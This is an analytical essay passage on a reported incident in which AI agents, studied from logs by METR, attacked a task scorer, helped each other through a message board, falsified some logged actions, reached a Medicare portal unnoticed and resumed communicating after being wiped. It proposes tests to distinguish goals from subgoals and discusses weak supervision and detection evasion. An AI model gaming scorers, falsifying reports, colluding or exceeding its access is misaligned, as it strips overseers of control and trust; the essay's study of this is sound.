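The agents are not self-governing on either reading. METR reports that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and over 90 per cent of those already active on the message board quickly joined in. At least one refused after noting in its reasoning that the activity was malicious, like the courier who won't deliver to a poisoner. But one refusal among hundreds of similar agents could also be chance. We would have to run the same agent many times, with and without the reason it gave, to find out whether that reason mattered.

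### What evidence would separate the readings?

If an agent pursues something only as a means, it should stop when the means no longer serves the end. Kenton and colleagues separated the mouse's goal from its means in this way, and researchers could do the same for agents like these in a sealed copy of the test:

| Change to the test | If the behaviour is a subgoal | If it is an end in itself |
|---|---|---|
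| Give full marks for correctly reporting that a task is impossible | Agents report it and stop trying to fool the scorer | They keep trying |
| Remove the scorer and tell the agents so | They lose interest in how scoring works | They go on investigating it |
| Make helping other agents costly and of no use to the helper's task | They stop helping | They keep helping |
| Give the agents unrelated work | The behaviour doesn't appear | It appears again |

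The agents would have to believe the change was real, since an agent that suspected a trick might carry on for that reason. Behaviour that persisted could also be a habit from training rather than the pursuit of a goal. Researchers could check by blocking the usual method. An agent with a habit would repeat the method or stop, while one with a goal would look for another way to get the same result.

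These tests would be hard to run on the agents that took part. OpenAI deactivated the research model that most of them used, and METR had access only to the records. By agreement, METR's investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine such questions after an incident, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

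Training records would help explain where an inclination came from, but they wouldn't settle what it has become. Even if OpenAI found that it had once rewarded agents for helping each other, the agents might now help only when they expect something in return, or they might help regardless. Similarly, a courier whose parents rewarded honesty may still be honest when nobody is offering a reward.

The agents' logged reasoning is the main evidence so far, and it has weaknesses. The purpose a model writes down may not be what produced its behaviour. About 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained actions the agents had falsified, though all the cases METR found were small trials. There was also far too much material for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it and found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying.

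On this evidence, the subgoal reading explains the attack itself better, because nearly everything METR describes was connected with the scorer. The willingness to help other agents is harder to classify, because it could be a trained habit, obedience to messages that looked like instructions, or a goal the agents pursue for its own sake. Only tests like those in the table could distinguish these explanations.

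### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI agents gained access to an online portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme that mainly covers older people. OpenAI did not learn of this until August. Concluding from this delay that the agents were acting on their own behalf would repeat the argument from operator ignorance.

But an earlier alarm would have changed only when OpenAI found out, not what the agents had already done, so the delay measures OpenAI's supervision.

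If the delay means that nobody at OpenAI knew about the access, then nobody there was deliberately guiding the agents through it. But the agents might have been following a user's request, carrying out a step in an assigned task, or responding to messages from other agents. The dates alone don't establish which, or whether anyone other than OpenAI should be held responsible for what happened.

Supervision can fail because an operator keeps no record of what an agent did, nobody reads the record, or the reader doesn't recognise the problem. When the records are very large, an operator can miss a problem even though the evidence is in them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-fragments long, and METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days of analysis.

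Noticing a problem isn't always enough to stop it either. Agents had been leaving each other messages before the July attack, and on 4 July their heavy activity caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI investigated, wiped the messages and restarted its tests on 7 July. By the next day, new agents had found ways to communicate again.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had found and shared incidents of open misbehaviour, since a company that catches these has a better chance of catching something worse. It also said it could become more worried if later models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. If an operator records no incidents for a month, its agents may have done only what people asked, or nobody may have noticed what else they did.
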